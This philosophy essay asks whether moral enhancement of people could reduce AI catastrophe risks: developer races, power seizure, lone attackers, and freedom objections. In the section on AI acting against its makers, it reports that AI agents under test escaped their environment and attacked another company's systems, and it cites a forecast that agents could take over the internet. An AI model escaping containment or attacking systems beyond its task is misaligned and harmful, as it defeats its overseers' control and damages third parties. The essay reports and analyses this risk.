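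However, the assurance game assumes that slowing alone is worse for the world than joining the race, which is a convenient assumption for AI companies. If the outcome when only one developer slows were worth 7 instead of 0, an altruistic Alder would slow whatever Birch did. Anthropic's argument for the assumption is plausible when the remaining developers are much more careless, but not when they are about as careful. Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. An executive with that much to lose may find it easy to believe that racing is best for everyone, and becoming more altruistic would not necessarily make her honest enough with herself to correct this.

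Eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It did not wait for its rivals to do the same, so concern can evidently achieve something without assurance. But a leading company may lose little from a few weeks' delay, and Amodei said at the same time that only a law could make slowing down widespread. The signatures on the letter are weaker evidence of concern. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories ask for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown, and that one of them, from Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than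 good. Together, the events suggest that concern at the leading companies is strong enough for short delays, and that lack of assurance is much of what prevents longer ones.

Moral enhancement might indirectly provide assurance if Alder knew that Birch's executives had become more altruistic. But Alder would have to trust a report about their motives, and even two altruistic developers will race if each is unsure what the other expects. Douglas's fishermen could observe each other's motives but not each other's catches. An evaluator inside an AI company, by contrast, can check what the company does much more easily than what its executives want, so evaluators look like a more direct remedy than enhancement.

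Governments may lack concern as well as assurance. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Favouring one's own country less would probably help here. Yet a president who cared equally about everyone on Earth might still refuse to slow down if she believed that a rival government would use the technology to oppress people. Amodei (2026) argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete pause is undesirable because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

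Even if every AI executive wanted to slow down, they would need a lawful way to agree on it. Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats safety agreements as a legal risk that AI companies have to manage.

### Seizure of power by a few

A president, general or chief executive who controlled AI far more capable than anyone else's might use it to seize and keep power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and informers, and some have fallen because those people stopped obeying. If AI could do most of their work, the consciences of ordinary people would offer much less protection. The motives of the few people in control, and of any engineers and officers they still needed, would matter most.

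Rakić and Ćirković fear that a future totalitarian state would be more stable than earlier ones, because better surveillance could leave people no private space to resist in. They want moral enhancement to give people a long-term perspective and more respect for the freedom of others. Only respect for freedom would clearly help against a seizure of power, because planning decades ahead makes a tyrant more dangerous.

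Moral enhancement could in theory help more with this danger than with the other three, because changing a few dozen people might be enough. But the people who most want power would be the least willing to lose that desire and the best able to refuse enhancement. Enhancing everyone else could make matters worse if it left them more trusting and therefore easier to rule.

The danger would remain even if everyone meant well. A chief executive who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe might decide that she can do so only by taking control of her rivals' computers. The more she cares about future generations, the more justified she may feel. She might rule kindly, but she would eventually hand her powers to a successor who might not. Governments could arrive at the same result step by step. Rakić and Ćirković think that measures against terrorism or climate change might lead to totalitarian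 rule, even though they were meant to save lives.

Laws and internal controls can restrain leaders whatever their motives. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of very advanced AI restrict what insiders can do with it, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. A chief executive may also appoint the people who are supposed to control him. Better motives would still help, because a leader with a strong sense of justice would be more likely to accept such limits before he was tempted to break them.

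### AI systems that act against their makers' intentions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, describes the escape as one of the events that preceded the employees' letter. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so he is not neutral, but he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

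There is no sign that OpenAI's engineers wanted the attack. If a drug had doubled their sympathy for strangers the week before, they would not have known any more about what the agents were going to do. Unlike a terrorist's weapon, which is dangerous because of what the terrorist intends, an AI system can do harm that no human intends. Of the four dangers, this one would change least if everyone meant well.

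Motives still affect how thoroughly engineers test a system, whether they report problems, and whether they hold the system back when something looks wrong. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on choices like these, and that the right ones can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks that even the standards Anthropic aims for are far too low for a race to superintelligence.

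Conscientious and skilful engineers could remove most of the danger if Amodei is right, whereas if thezvi is right, good motives would help mainly by persuading people not to build such systems yet. But an altruistic engineer who agrees with Amodei will carry on with a clear conscience, and will stop only if thezvi persuades her. Better motives would not settle this disagreement, which is largely about what engineers can control.

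Even Persson and Savulescu's claim that moral enhancement is necessary is doubtful when the danger is unintended AI behaviour. No company wants its agents to attack strangers, if only because of the lawsuits and lost customers. If someone discovered a cheap, reliable way to prevent such attacks, even selfish companies would have good reason to use it. Altruism becomes important when safety is expensive and most of the harm would fall on other people.

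### Whether enhancement could arrive in time

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at most kinds of work range from a few years to several decades. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is about one kind of attack, not AI that surpasses people at everything. Some dangers could therefore become serious long before others.

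A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to go from the laboratory to patients. A project that began in 2027 might produce a drug for moral enhancement by about 2037, if it succeeded at all. Doctors could prescribe an existing drug much sooner, but researchers would still have to test whether it improved people's conduct over several years.

Genetic selection is slower. If parents selected embryos in 2027, the children would turn 18 in about 2046 and reach 35, the minimum age for a US president, in about 2063.

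If the most dangerous systems arrive by 2035, neither a new moral enhancement drug nor genetic selection will have affected the people who build them. If they arrive in 2050, executives and engineers might have had such a drug for more than a decade, but people born through genetic selection would be only about 22, and few would be in senior positions. Genetic selection could matter only if the systems arrive as late as the longest forecasts predict.

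Slowing AI down would not change this comparison much. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on making AI safer, but developing a drug or raising a child takes longer than that. A delay of 20 years would be long enough, but to agree on one, governments and companies would already need much of the cooperation that moral enhancement was supposed to make possible.

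AI might also speed up the search for a drug that makes people morally better. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a system capable of that might also find a way to strengthen altruism. But powerful AI would then arrive while people still had their current motives. If chatbots that help people think about moral questions work, they could reach millions of users much sooner than any drug.

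Moral enhancement would still be of some use if it arrived late. People will be able to misuse AI, or seize power with it, for as long as the technology exists, so a drug that became available in 2040 could still reduce both dangers. It would help much less with a reckless race or a loss of control, because either could do its worst harm in the first few years of very powerful AI.

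## Would everyone have to be enhanced?

A moral drug that became available in 2040 could help prevent the misuse of AI only if the right people took it. Persson and Savulescu saw this difficulty in 2008 and concluded that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, since "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them" (quoted in Gibson 2020, *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*). Gibson reports that they have since moved away from this position, although their 2017 article still does not rule out enhancing people without consent.

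The same reasoning supports an objection to the whole project. If one person can cause a catastrophe, a programme that misses that person has failed, however many others it improves. Even a compulsory programme would have to cover every country, since an attacker could live in one that did not take part. Gibson (2022), in *Too Clever for Our Own Good?*, thinks it practically impossible to get every government to agree.

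Gibson compares leaving even a tiny risk to playing Russian roulette. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because anyone can refuse to play Russian roulette, whereas humanity cannot easily give up its dangerous technology. Someone forced to play would much prefer a one-in-600 chance of being shot to a one-in-six chance. Partial enhancement would likewise be worth having if it reduced the danger enough.

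### A model of the lone attacker

Suppose there are *N* people in the world and a share *q* of them would cause a catastrophe if they could. Each of these dangerous people has a chance *a* of succeeding in any given year. An enhancement reaches a share *c* of them, and *e* is its efficacy, the share of those it reaches who lose the wish to attack. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is then *N* × *q* × *a* × (1 − *ce*). If attacks are independent of one another and these numbers stay the same, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is:

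*P* = 1 − exp(−*N q a* (1 − *c e*) *T*)

In an illustrative world of 8 billion people, one person in 100 million is dangerous, or 80 people in total. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the enhancement always works (*e* = 1), and the period is 50 years. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the results show only how the formula behaves.

| Coverage of the 80 dangerous people (*c*) | Expected catastrophes in 50 years | Probability of at least one |
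|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4% |

Enhancing half of the dangerous people hardly lowers the chance of a catastrophe, because at least one is almost as likely when the expected number is two as when it is four. But it raises the average wait for the first catastrophe from 12.5 years to 25, and enhancing 90 per cent raises it to 125. If scientists could use those years to develop better vaccines or ways of detecting an attack, partial enhancement would be worth more than it appears from the table.

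Coverage in the table means the share of the 80 dangerous people who take the drug, not the share of the whole population. If everyone on Earth except those 80 took it, more than 99.99 per cent of humanity would be enhanced and the risk would still be 98 per cent. If 79 of the 80 took it and nobody else did, the risk would be about 5 per cent. If a government announced that nine in ten citizens had volunteered, the public would therefore still know almost nothing about its safety from lone attackers.

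Making enhancement compulsory would raise coverage but not make the drug work better. If all 80 people took a drug that worked on 90 per cent of them, the risk would be 33 per cent, the same as if only 90 per cent of them took a drug that always worked. Universal coverage is therefore not enough unless the drug is also extremely reliable.

The results also depend heavily on how many dangerous people there are. If only one person in 10 billion were dangerous, the risk would be about 4 per cent with no enhancement. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) argues that only someone who wanted both to die and to kill everyone else would press a "doomsday button" that destroyed humanity. That excludes most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it. But Torres thinks that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed the button.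 Many more people might be willing to cause a lesser catastrophe that they expected to survive.

AI could affect this calculation mainly by giving attackers skills they lack. If it made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, enhancing 90 per cent of them would only return the risk to 98 per cent, where it started. Better security has the opposite effect. If it cut each attacker's chance of success to a hundredth, the risk would fall to 4 per cent without anyone being enhanced. Security measures also work without the attacker's agreement, which is a considerable advantage over a voluntary programme.

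### Bostrom on the destructive few

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines what might have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, or confiscated all the world's glass.

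Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have as wide a range of motives as they do now. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

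Some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. That would be more than 8,000 people, at least 100 times the share in the illustration above. Even if a perfect drug reached 99 per cent of them, the formula gives a risk of at least 98 per cent.

He considers changing people's preferences as a remedy. He thinks this is unpromising for weapons that individuals could use, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon will be. If a weapon lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

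Halving the number of attackers would achieve little. Killing 15 per cent of 8 billion people means killing 1.2 billion. That would take 1,200 attackers if each killed a million people, 120 if each killed ten million, 12 if each killed a hundred million, and only one or two with the worst weapons. With either 8,000 or 4,000 successful attackers, any of the five weapons would devastate civilisation. Even cutting the number to 800 would protect only against the weakest weapon.

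This is a strong argument against relying on moral enhancement to stop lone attackers, but it also applies to Bostrom's preferred remedies. He argues that general protection against such weapons would require governments to watch everyone all the time. In his example, each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and an officer can send a drone to investigate. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output. But the tags would have to be compulsory, and a country that did not use them could shelter an attacker. The main practical difference is that an officer can see immediately when someone has taken off a tag, whereas a doctor may be unable to tell whether a moral drug has worked. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the disadvantages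 of such surveillance.

Ćirković and Rakić proposed voluntary moral enhancement. In a later reply to Bostrom, Ćirković instead suggests deradicalising people to reduce the apocalyptic residual. This targets the right group, but it would still have to reach people nobody has identified yet, and Bostrom's point about halving would apply to it too.

### Where partial coverage can be enough

Collective problems such as climate change are different, because the people who refused enhancement would not undo what the rest had achieved.

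Through voting, a small change in motives can have a much larger effect. Suppose 48 per cent of voters favour a carbon tax and 52 per cent oppose it. A treatment that changed the minds of one opponent in 20 would raise support to 50.6 per cent, even if the most selfish voters all refused it. Once the tax became law, those who had refused the treatment would have to pay it along with everyone else.

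Bostrom is less hopeful about collective problems. He imagines a technology that saves each user some fraction of annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population uses it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the population. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt that many, this would prevent the catastrophe only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

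This is persuasive if each person decides alone. But someone who would use the technology while it was legal might still vote to ban it, because a ban would also restrain everyone else. Similarly, Bostrom accepts in an endnote citing Persson and Savulescu that a slight increase in benevolence among many people might make a society cooperative enough to support stronger governance. Voters who cared more about future generations might elect governments that regulate AI developers more strictly. Not every voter would need to change, but enough would have to in each country where powerful AI is built.

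Enhancing only some people would protect less against accidents than against deliberate harm, and Torres argues that far more people could cause an existential disaster by mistake than would cause one on purpose.

### Gibson's herd immunity

Gibson accepts that the most dangerous people would refuse a voluntary enhancement, but argues that it might change their behaviour indirectly. Vaccines similarly protect some people who never receive them, through herd immunity. When enough people are immune, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out.

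The standard formula for the threshold uses *R*, the number of new cases each case would cause in a population with no immunity. If a share *v* of people are completely immune, each case causes *R*(1 − *v*) new cases, which is less than one when *v* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. For an infection with *R* = 3, the threshold is two-thirds, so the remaining third of the population can go without the vaccine.

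Gibson thinks that behaviour spreads in a similar way. He cites Foulk and colleagues (2016), who argue that rudeness at work can pass from one person to a second and then to a third who has never met the first. If enough people took an enhancement that stopped them from catching such behaviour, it would no longer spread so far. People who refused the enhancement would also live and work among people who behaved well, and Gibson expects good behaviour to be contagious too. He concludes that a voluntary programme might work if enough people joined it.

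If *R* were 3 for some kind of cruelty, enhancing just over two-thirds of people would make it die down. But this assumes that the enhancement fully protects everyone who takes it. If it protected only 80 per cent of them, more than 83 per cent of people would have to take it. If it protected fewer than two-thirds of those who took it, the cruelty could keep spreading even after everyone had taken it.

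Gibson admits that nobody knows where the threshold for immoral behaviour lies. It may be impossible to find, because people and their surroundings vary so much, and it may be so high that only compulsion could reach it. He also accepts that individuals and small groups could still try to cause ultimate harm, so police and counterterrorism services would remain necessary. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his claim that a voluntary programme could reduce the most dangerous behaviour as much as a compulsory one.

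Even stopping contagion completely might leave a serious danger. Suppose that, of the 80 dangerous people in the earlier illustration, 72 had caught the wish to attack from others and eight had come to it alone. If herd immunity prevented all 72 from ever wanting to attack, the eight would remain, and the risk over 50 years would fall from 98 per cent to 33 per cent.

The formula also assumes that people mix at random. A man who wants to kill strangers may spend his time in an online forum with a few hundred others who feel as he does. If none of them is enhanced, their ideas can spread within the forum just as before, even if 90 per cent of the country is immune. People with extreme views often look for one another, so a population's average coverage may matter much less than Gibson supposes.

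His argument is more convincing about ordinary misconduct among people who meet every day. If most of the engineers at an AI company openly reported safety problems, a timid colleague might start reporting them too. The company would not have to enhance her, or perhaps anyone, since good managers can also help honesty spread.

### Could partial enhancement make matters worse?

Partial enhancement might do harm as well as achieve too little. Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that it could increase the threat from some malicious people while reducing the threat from others, and concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

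Torres's other work suggests whom moral enhancement might make more dangerous. Torres (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discusses negative utilitarians, who believe that the ultimate aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to favour destroying humanity, because people who do not exist cannot suffer. Torres also lists ecoterrorists who think only human extinction can save the biosphere, and fanatics who believe the world must end to be saved. A drug that strengthened moral motives might make such people more determined, as it might the bomber who believes he is avenging an injustice. It might equally make them recoil from killing, so its effect on any one of them would be hard to predict.

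A numerical example shows how Torres's conclusion could be right. Suppose that 70 of the 80 dangerous people want revenge on society and ten sincerely believe that destroying humanity would be good. The drug removes the wish for revenge, but it makes the ten idealists try harder, so each becomes twice as dangerous. If nobody can obtain the drug, there are 80 attackers. If the drug is voluntary, the vengeful refuse it and the idealists take it, so the total danger is equivalent to 90 ordinary attackers. If it is compulsory, only the idealists remain dangerous, and they are equivalent to 20. Compulsion is then the best of the three policies, and a voluntary programme is worse than none.

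But if more than ten of the 70 vengeful people volunteer, perhaps because they are tired of being angry, offering the drug is safer than withholding it. Compulsion would also leave as much danger as 20 attackers pose, which by the formula still means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. The case for "compulsory or not at all" therefore depends on how many people of each kind there are and who would volunteer, both of which are unknown.

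Partial enhancement could also backfire if selfish people exploited those who had become more cooperative. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which people choose an AI agent to act for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI lets its user cheat. Everyone can see which kind of AI the other person is using, but not what kind of person they are.

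People in the model meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In Ao and Wu's illustrative numbers, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who like mutual cooperation enough to cooperate when they think there is at least an even chance that the other person will too.

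Suppose 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. Without moral AI, they always think the other person is more likely to cheat than to cooperate, so everyone cheats and earns 1. Once moral AI is available, 70 per cent of the cooperators adopt it. Everyone can see that a moral AI will not cheat, so other cooperators cooperate with its users, while selfish people cheat them. The cooperators now earn about 1.3 on average and the selfish people about 2.1, so both groups gain, but the selfish gain more.

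Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The share of cooperators therefore falls until it reaches one-sixth, at which point nobody has a reason to use the moral AI and everyone goes back to cheating. The technology improves behavior for a while but leaves fewer cooperators than before. If people cannot always see which AI someone is using, the decline stops sooner, because the moral AI is then less useful to cooperators and they give it up earlier.

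Enhancing everyone would solve the problem only if something kept people from switching afterward. If everyone used the moral AI, a selfish person who switched to the unconstrained one would earn 5 instead of 3, so others would have reason to follow him.

A right to refuse interaction might do this. If moral AI users refuse to deal with anyone who has an unconstrained AI, a selfish person must adopt the moral AI to trade at all. Everyone can then cooperate and earn 3, and the cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage. Ao and Wu show that this outcome is possible but not guaranteed, because selfish people keep their advantage in other stable patterns of behaviour, even though everyone is free to refuse.

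The danger is real, but the model probably exaggerates it for moral enhancement. The model's moral AI has to cooperate even with someone it can see is about to cheat, whereas a person with a strong sense of justice could stop dealing with a cheat. The decline also depends on assuming that people who earn more become more common, and human dispositions may not change in that way, or may take generations to do so. Ao and Wu offer no data on how quickly the decline would happen. The model seems to fit companies better, since a company that loses money to less scrupulous rivals may go bankrupt within a few years.

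Refusing to deal with people who cheat is at best a remedy for exploitation in business or politics. A shopkeeper can stop trading with a known cheat, but refusing to deal with someone who starts an epidemic does not protect its victims.

### Enhancing only the people who matter most

If a few people hold most of the power to cause a catastrophe, a programme could concentrate on them. Bostrom thinks that changing preferences is more promising in such cases. For example, a dangerous new biological technique might need special equipment, so that for some years only scientists in certain laboratories could use it. Better screening of applicants to those laboratories could then noticeably reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare for when anyone could use the technique. He points out that under the present system a dangerous applicant can look for a country with laxer rules, and that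 the rules concentrate on access to materials such as samples of microbes, although information is increasingly the greater worry.

The same reasoning applies to states. A weapon that gave an advantage to whoever attacked first would be much less alarming if the few states that had it felt about one another the way Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks such a change would be difficult, but easier than changing almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

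Partial coverage also works better in a small group. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous AI system through carelessness about other people. The chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. If enhancement made the leaders of four companies perfectly conscientious, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller if the fifth company took more risks once its rivals slowed down, or if new companies entered the market.

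Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want to keep malevolent people out of power. They mean people with very high levels of at least some of four traits, narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They think malevolent people may be more common among leaders than in the general population, because such people want power and are often good at getting it. They warn that a malevolent ruler with advanced AI might hold power permanently. They also admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to some of the broader dangers is fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in a ruler who did enormous harm, and political instability or an extreme ideology may explain part of that harm.

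Their proposal is mostly about screening rather than enhancement, and they know of no established treatment for malevolence. They would like researchers to develop tests that people cannot cheat. Most present tests use interviews or questionnaires, and a clever psychopath can lie in both. Former colleagues might give a more honest picture, though the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans could be harder to cheat, for instance if they showed that the candidate felt pleasure at seeing someone in pain, but this would need substantial scientific progress. Another problem is that most of the psychopaths scientists study are in prison, and the most dangerous ones are careful enough to stay out of it.

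Even an imperfect test for malevolence might be useful in filling powerful posts. If 100 of 10,000 candidates for senior positions were malevolent, a test that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly accused 5 per cent of the others would identify 90 people correctly and 495 wrongly. That is unfair to the 495, but they would lose only the chance of a particular job, and further investigation might clear many of them. Althaus and Baumann compare the process to a security clearance, for which officials already interview an applicant's former spouses and neighbours. They add that the tests could be valuable even if only a few companies or government departments used them.

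The same approach would not work for finding lone attackers. Even if a much better test wrongly flagged only one person in 1,000, testing the whole world to find the 80 dangerous people would also flag about 8 million harmless ones. No government could investigate them all properly, and giving a moral drug to everyone flagged would mean treating about 100,000 harmless people for each dangerous one.

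Althaus and Baumann would also screen some people who do not look powerful. Several proposals for making AI safe rely on people whose judgements guide the system as it becomes more capable. If one of these people were a sadist, his values might influence a machine that later affected millions of people. This group could be small, and its employer could require screening for the job.

Genetic selection is the closest they come to enhancement. They do not advocate genetic enhancement in general, but think that parents and doctors who adopt it should select against embryos with an extreme genetic tendency towards malevolence, for example those above the 99th percentile. This would leave the average personality almost unchanged. It would matter most for children also selected for very high intelligence, who might one day hold great power. However, genes explain only part of the variation in personality,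 and many dangerous people would still be born to parents who had not used the technology.

A dishonest government could misuse the tests to declare its opponents psychopaths. There are also practical difficulties. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that the organisation knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

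Screening keeps people out of positions of power, which makes enhancement unnecessary in many of the cases where it would be easiest to arrange. If a company discovers that a candidate for chief executive is a psychopath, it can appoint somebody else instead of trying to improve his morals. Enhancement would be more useful for a capable person with a lesser fault, such as an executive who cares too little about strangers but whose knowledge of AI would be hard to replace. Neither method is much use with a dictator who already controls the army and the courts, unless he agrees to it.

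## Freedom, compulsion and secret enhancement

If the people who most need a moral drug would refuse it, a government could get them to take it only by paying them, forcing them or giving it to them secretly. John Harris thinks something valuable would be lost even if the drug worked perfectly, because people who cannot do wrong do not choose to be good.

### The freedom to fall

Harris takes this objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". God could have made Adam and Eve unable to sin, but only by taking away their freedom. Harris thinks moral enhancement would take away freedom in the same way. A man who finds a wallet and could easily keep it shows virtue by returning it. If a drug made him unable to keep it, returning it would no longer be a choice, and he would deserve no credit.

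Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are good by nature are still free. They believe that women are on average more altruistic and less aggressive than men, and point out that nobody thinks women less free for that reason. The reply works even if they are wrong about women. Someone so kind that she would never consider torturing a cat is not prevented from doing it; she just has no wish to. Persson and Savulescu want other people's moral motives to become as strong as hers, but not irresistible like a kleptomaniac's urge to steal.

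If a drug worked this way, the man with the wallet would still return it for a reason, and Harris's objection would fail. The objection works better against devices like Jack's implant, which control behaviour directly. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that such devices would not count as moral enhancements on Douglas's definition.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that moral bioenhancement leaves people free whichever theory of free will is true. If a choice can be free even when earlier causes fully determine it, then an enhanced person is just determined to do right more often, as a very good person already is. If free choices cannot be fully determined, then no drug can fully control them, and people will keep some freedom however well the drug works.

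This argument proves too much, since it would also show that a drug that made citizens obey their government left them free. If a drug raised someone's chance of doing right from 60 to 99 per cent, their choice would remain undetermined, but they might still have lost much of their freedom. Sparrow objects in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that freedom is also a relation between people, so whether someone is free depends partly on who changed their motives and what power those people have over them.

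Persson and Savulescu's other reply uses a type of example made famous by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969. Suppose an official called Ana is offered a bribe, weighs the reasons and refuses it. She does not know that a mechanism in her brain would have made her refuse if she had been about to accept. The mechanism never had to operate. Ana could not have decided otherwise, yet she seems to deserve as much credit as an official without the mechanism, because she refused for the same reasons. If so, people can be responsible for a choice even if they could not have chosen differently, and virtue does not require the freedom to fall.

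Harris compares Ana to someone in a room who does not know that the door is locked, and says that this person is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that the person still stays freely. If she could get up and try the door but does not bother because she wants to stay anyway, it would be odd for the freedom of her decision to depend on a lock she freely chose not to test.

In a later reply, Harris imagines a government that secretly cancels a man's passport. The man never tries to travel and never finds out, but Harris thinks the government has harmed him. In a similar example, a seriously ill woman hoards painkillers so that she can end her life if it becomes unbearable. Someone swaps them for sugar pills, and she dies naturally without trying to use them.

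Both sides are partly right. Ana deserves credit for refusing the bribe, which is a good answer to Harris's claim about virtue. But anyone who secretly installed the mechanism would have wronged her by removing an option, just as the government wronged the man with the passport. John Locke, who first used the locked room as an example, drew the same distinction. He thought the man inside stays voluntarily but is not free to leave.

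### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) extend the mechanism to everyone by imagining a computer that monitors every person's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes their mind or makes them forget the idea, without their noticing. It does not intervene in lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because Savulescu and Persson accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent something worse. They do not call the machine a moral enhancement, since it blocks decisions without strengthening moral motives.

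They conclude that freedom should not always come first. The law already forbids murder, and if also making it impossible is a loss, they think the absence of victims outweighs it. According to Specker and colleagues, the philosopher David DeGrazia similarly holds that moral behaviour is extremely important regardless of how free it is, while Jamie Bronstein doubts that moral perfection would be worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

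Harris finds the machine horrific. He objects that it would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from wrongs such as tax evasion, and that nobody's moral education is worth the torture of a child. Harris also asks who would control the machine. He thinks it would have to reason for itself and might reason badly. For example, it might decide that people sin because of what they see, and make all future children blind.

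Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine prevents. But they would put some acts, such as killing innocent people who do not consent, on a permanent list, and the machine would stop members of the assembly from deciding to remove them. For the list to be permanent, the machine would also have to stop the assembly from switching it off, because that would have the same effect as removing every act from the list. People could then never get rid of the machine, even if it began to malfunction.

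Sparrow thinks people under the machine would be unfree for a different reason. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Whoever controls the God Machine could likewise use it to change any motive, even if it has so far prevented only murders. Sparrow concludes that the machine would remove people's freedom altogether. This seems too strong, because a democratic government could also use its army against its citizens, and they are not slaves. They are protected partly because soldiers may refuse orders and citizens can vote the government out. A machine that can change people's motives could remove both protections.

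People who would never have hurt anyone would also lose something. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that people would seem unable to justifiably praise anyone, including themselves, for not committing terrible acts. A man who has never killed could not tell whether he owed this to his character or to the machine.

The thought experiment involves a machine that never makes mistakes and affects only people about to do something terrible. A moral drug would act on everyone who took it, all the time, including people who were never going to hurt anyone. The thought experiment therefore offers little support for compulsory drugs, even if Persson and Savulescu are right about the machine.

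Savulescu now presents the machine as a test of principle. In the interview *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), he discusses whether scientists should try to build one. He says real systems are imperfect, just as courts sometimes jail innocent people, and that misuse could cause enormous losses of freedom. But he would like researchers to explore narrower devices, such as an ankle bracelet that could detect when an adult was about to abuse a child and immobilise him until the police arrived.

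### Compulsion, schooling and fluoride

In a passage that Gibson quotes, Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that the stakes were high enough to make safe moral enhancement obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". Much depends on what counts as safe. A drug that seriously harmed only one person in 100,000 would seriously harm 80,000 people if eight billion took it.

Persson and Savulescu have never clearly abandoned compulsion, but it has become less prominent in their work. According to Gibson, they were still defending it in 2013. By 2016 they were writing mainly about strengthening people's motivation to do what they already think right. Harris accused them of backing away without admitting it, arguing that better motivation cannot ensure that no one destroys the world. Rakić and Ćirković observed in 2016 that the two no longer advocated compulsion but had not rejected it.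 Harris's complaint is fair. A voluntary programme might still reduce the risk of catastrophe, but Persson and Savulescu cannot offer it as a solution to the problem of the lone attacker.

Fluoridation is a poor comparison for adding a moral enhancement drug to the water. Residents know about the fluoride, and if they dislike it they can buy bottled water or vote for a council that will remove it. A drug that altered motives might also alter their willingness to object, which fluoride does not do. Fluoride also mainly benefits the people who drink it, whereas moral enhancement is largely for the sake of others. Compulsory vaccination is closer in that respect, but vaccines do not change people's motives.

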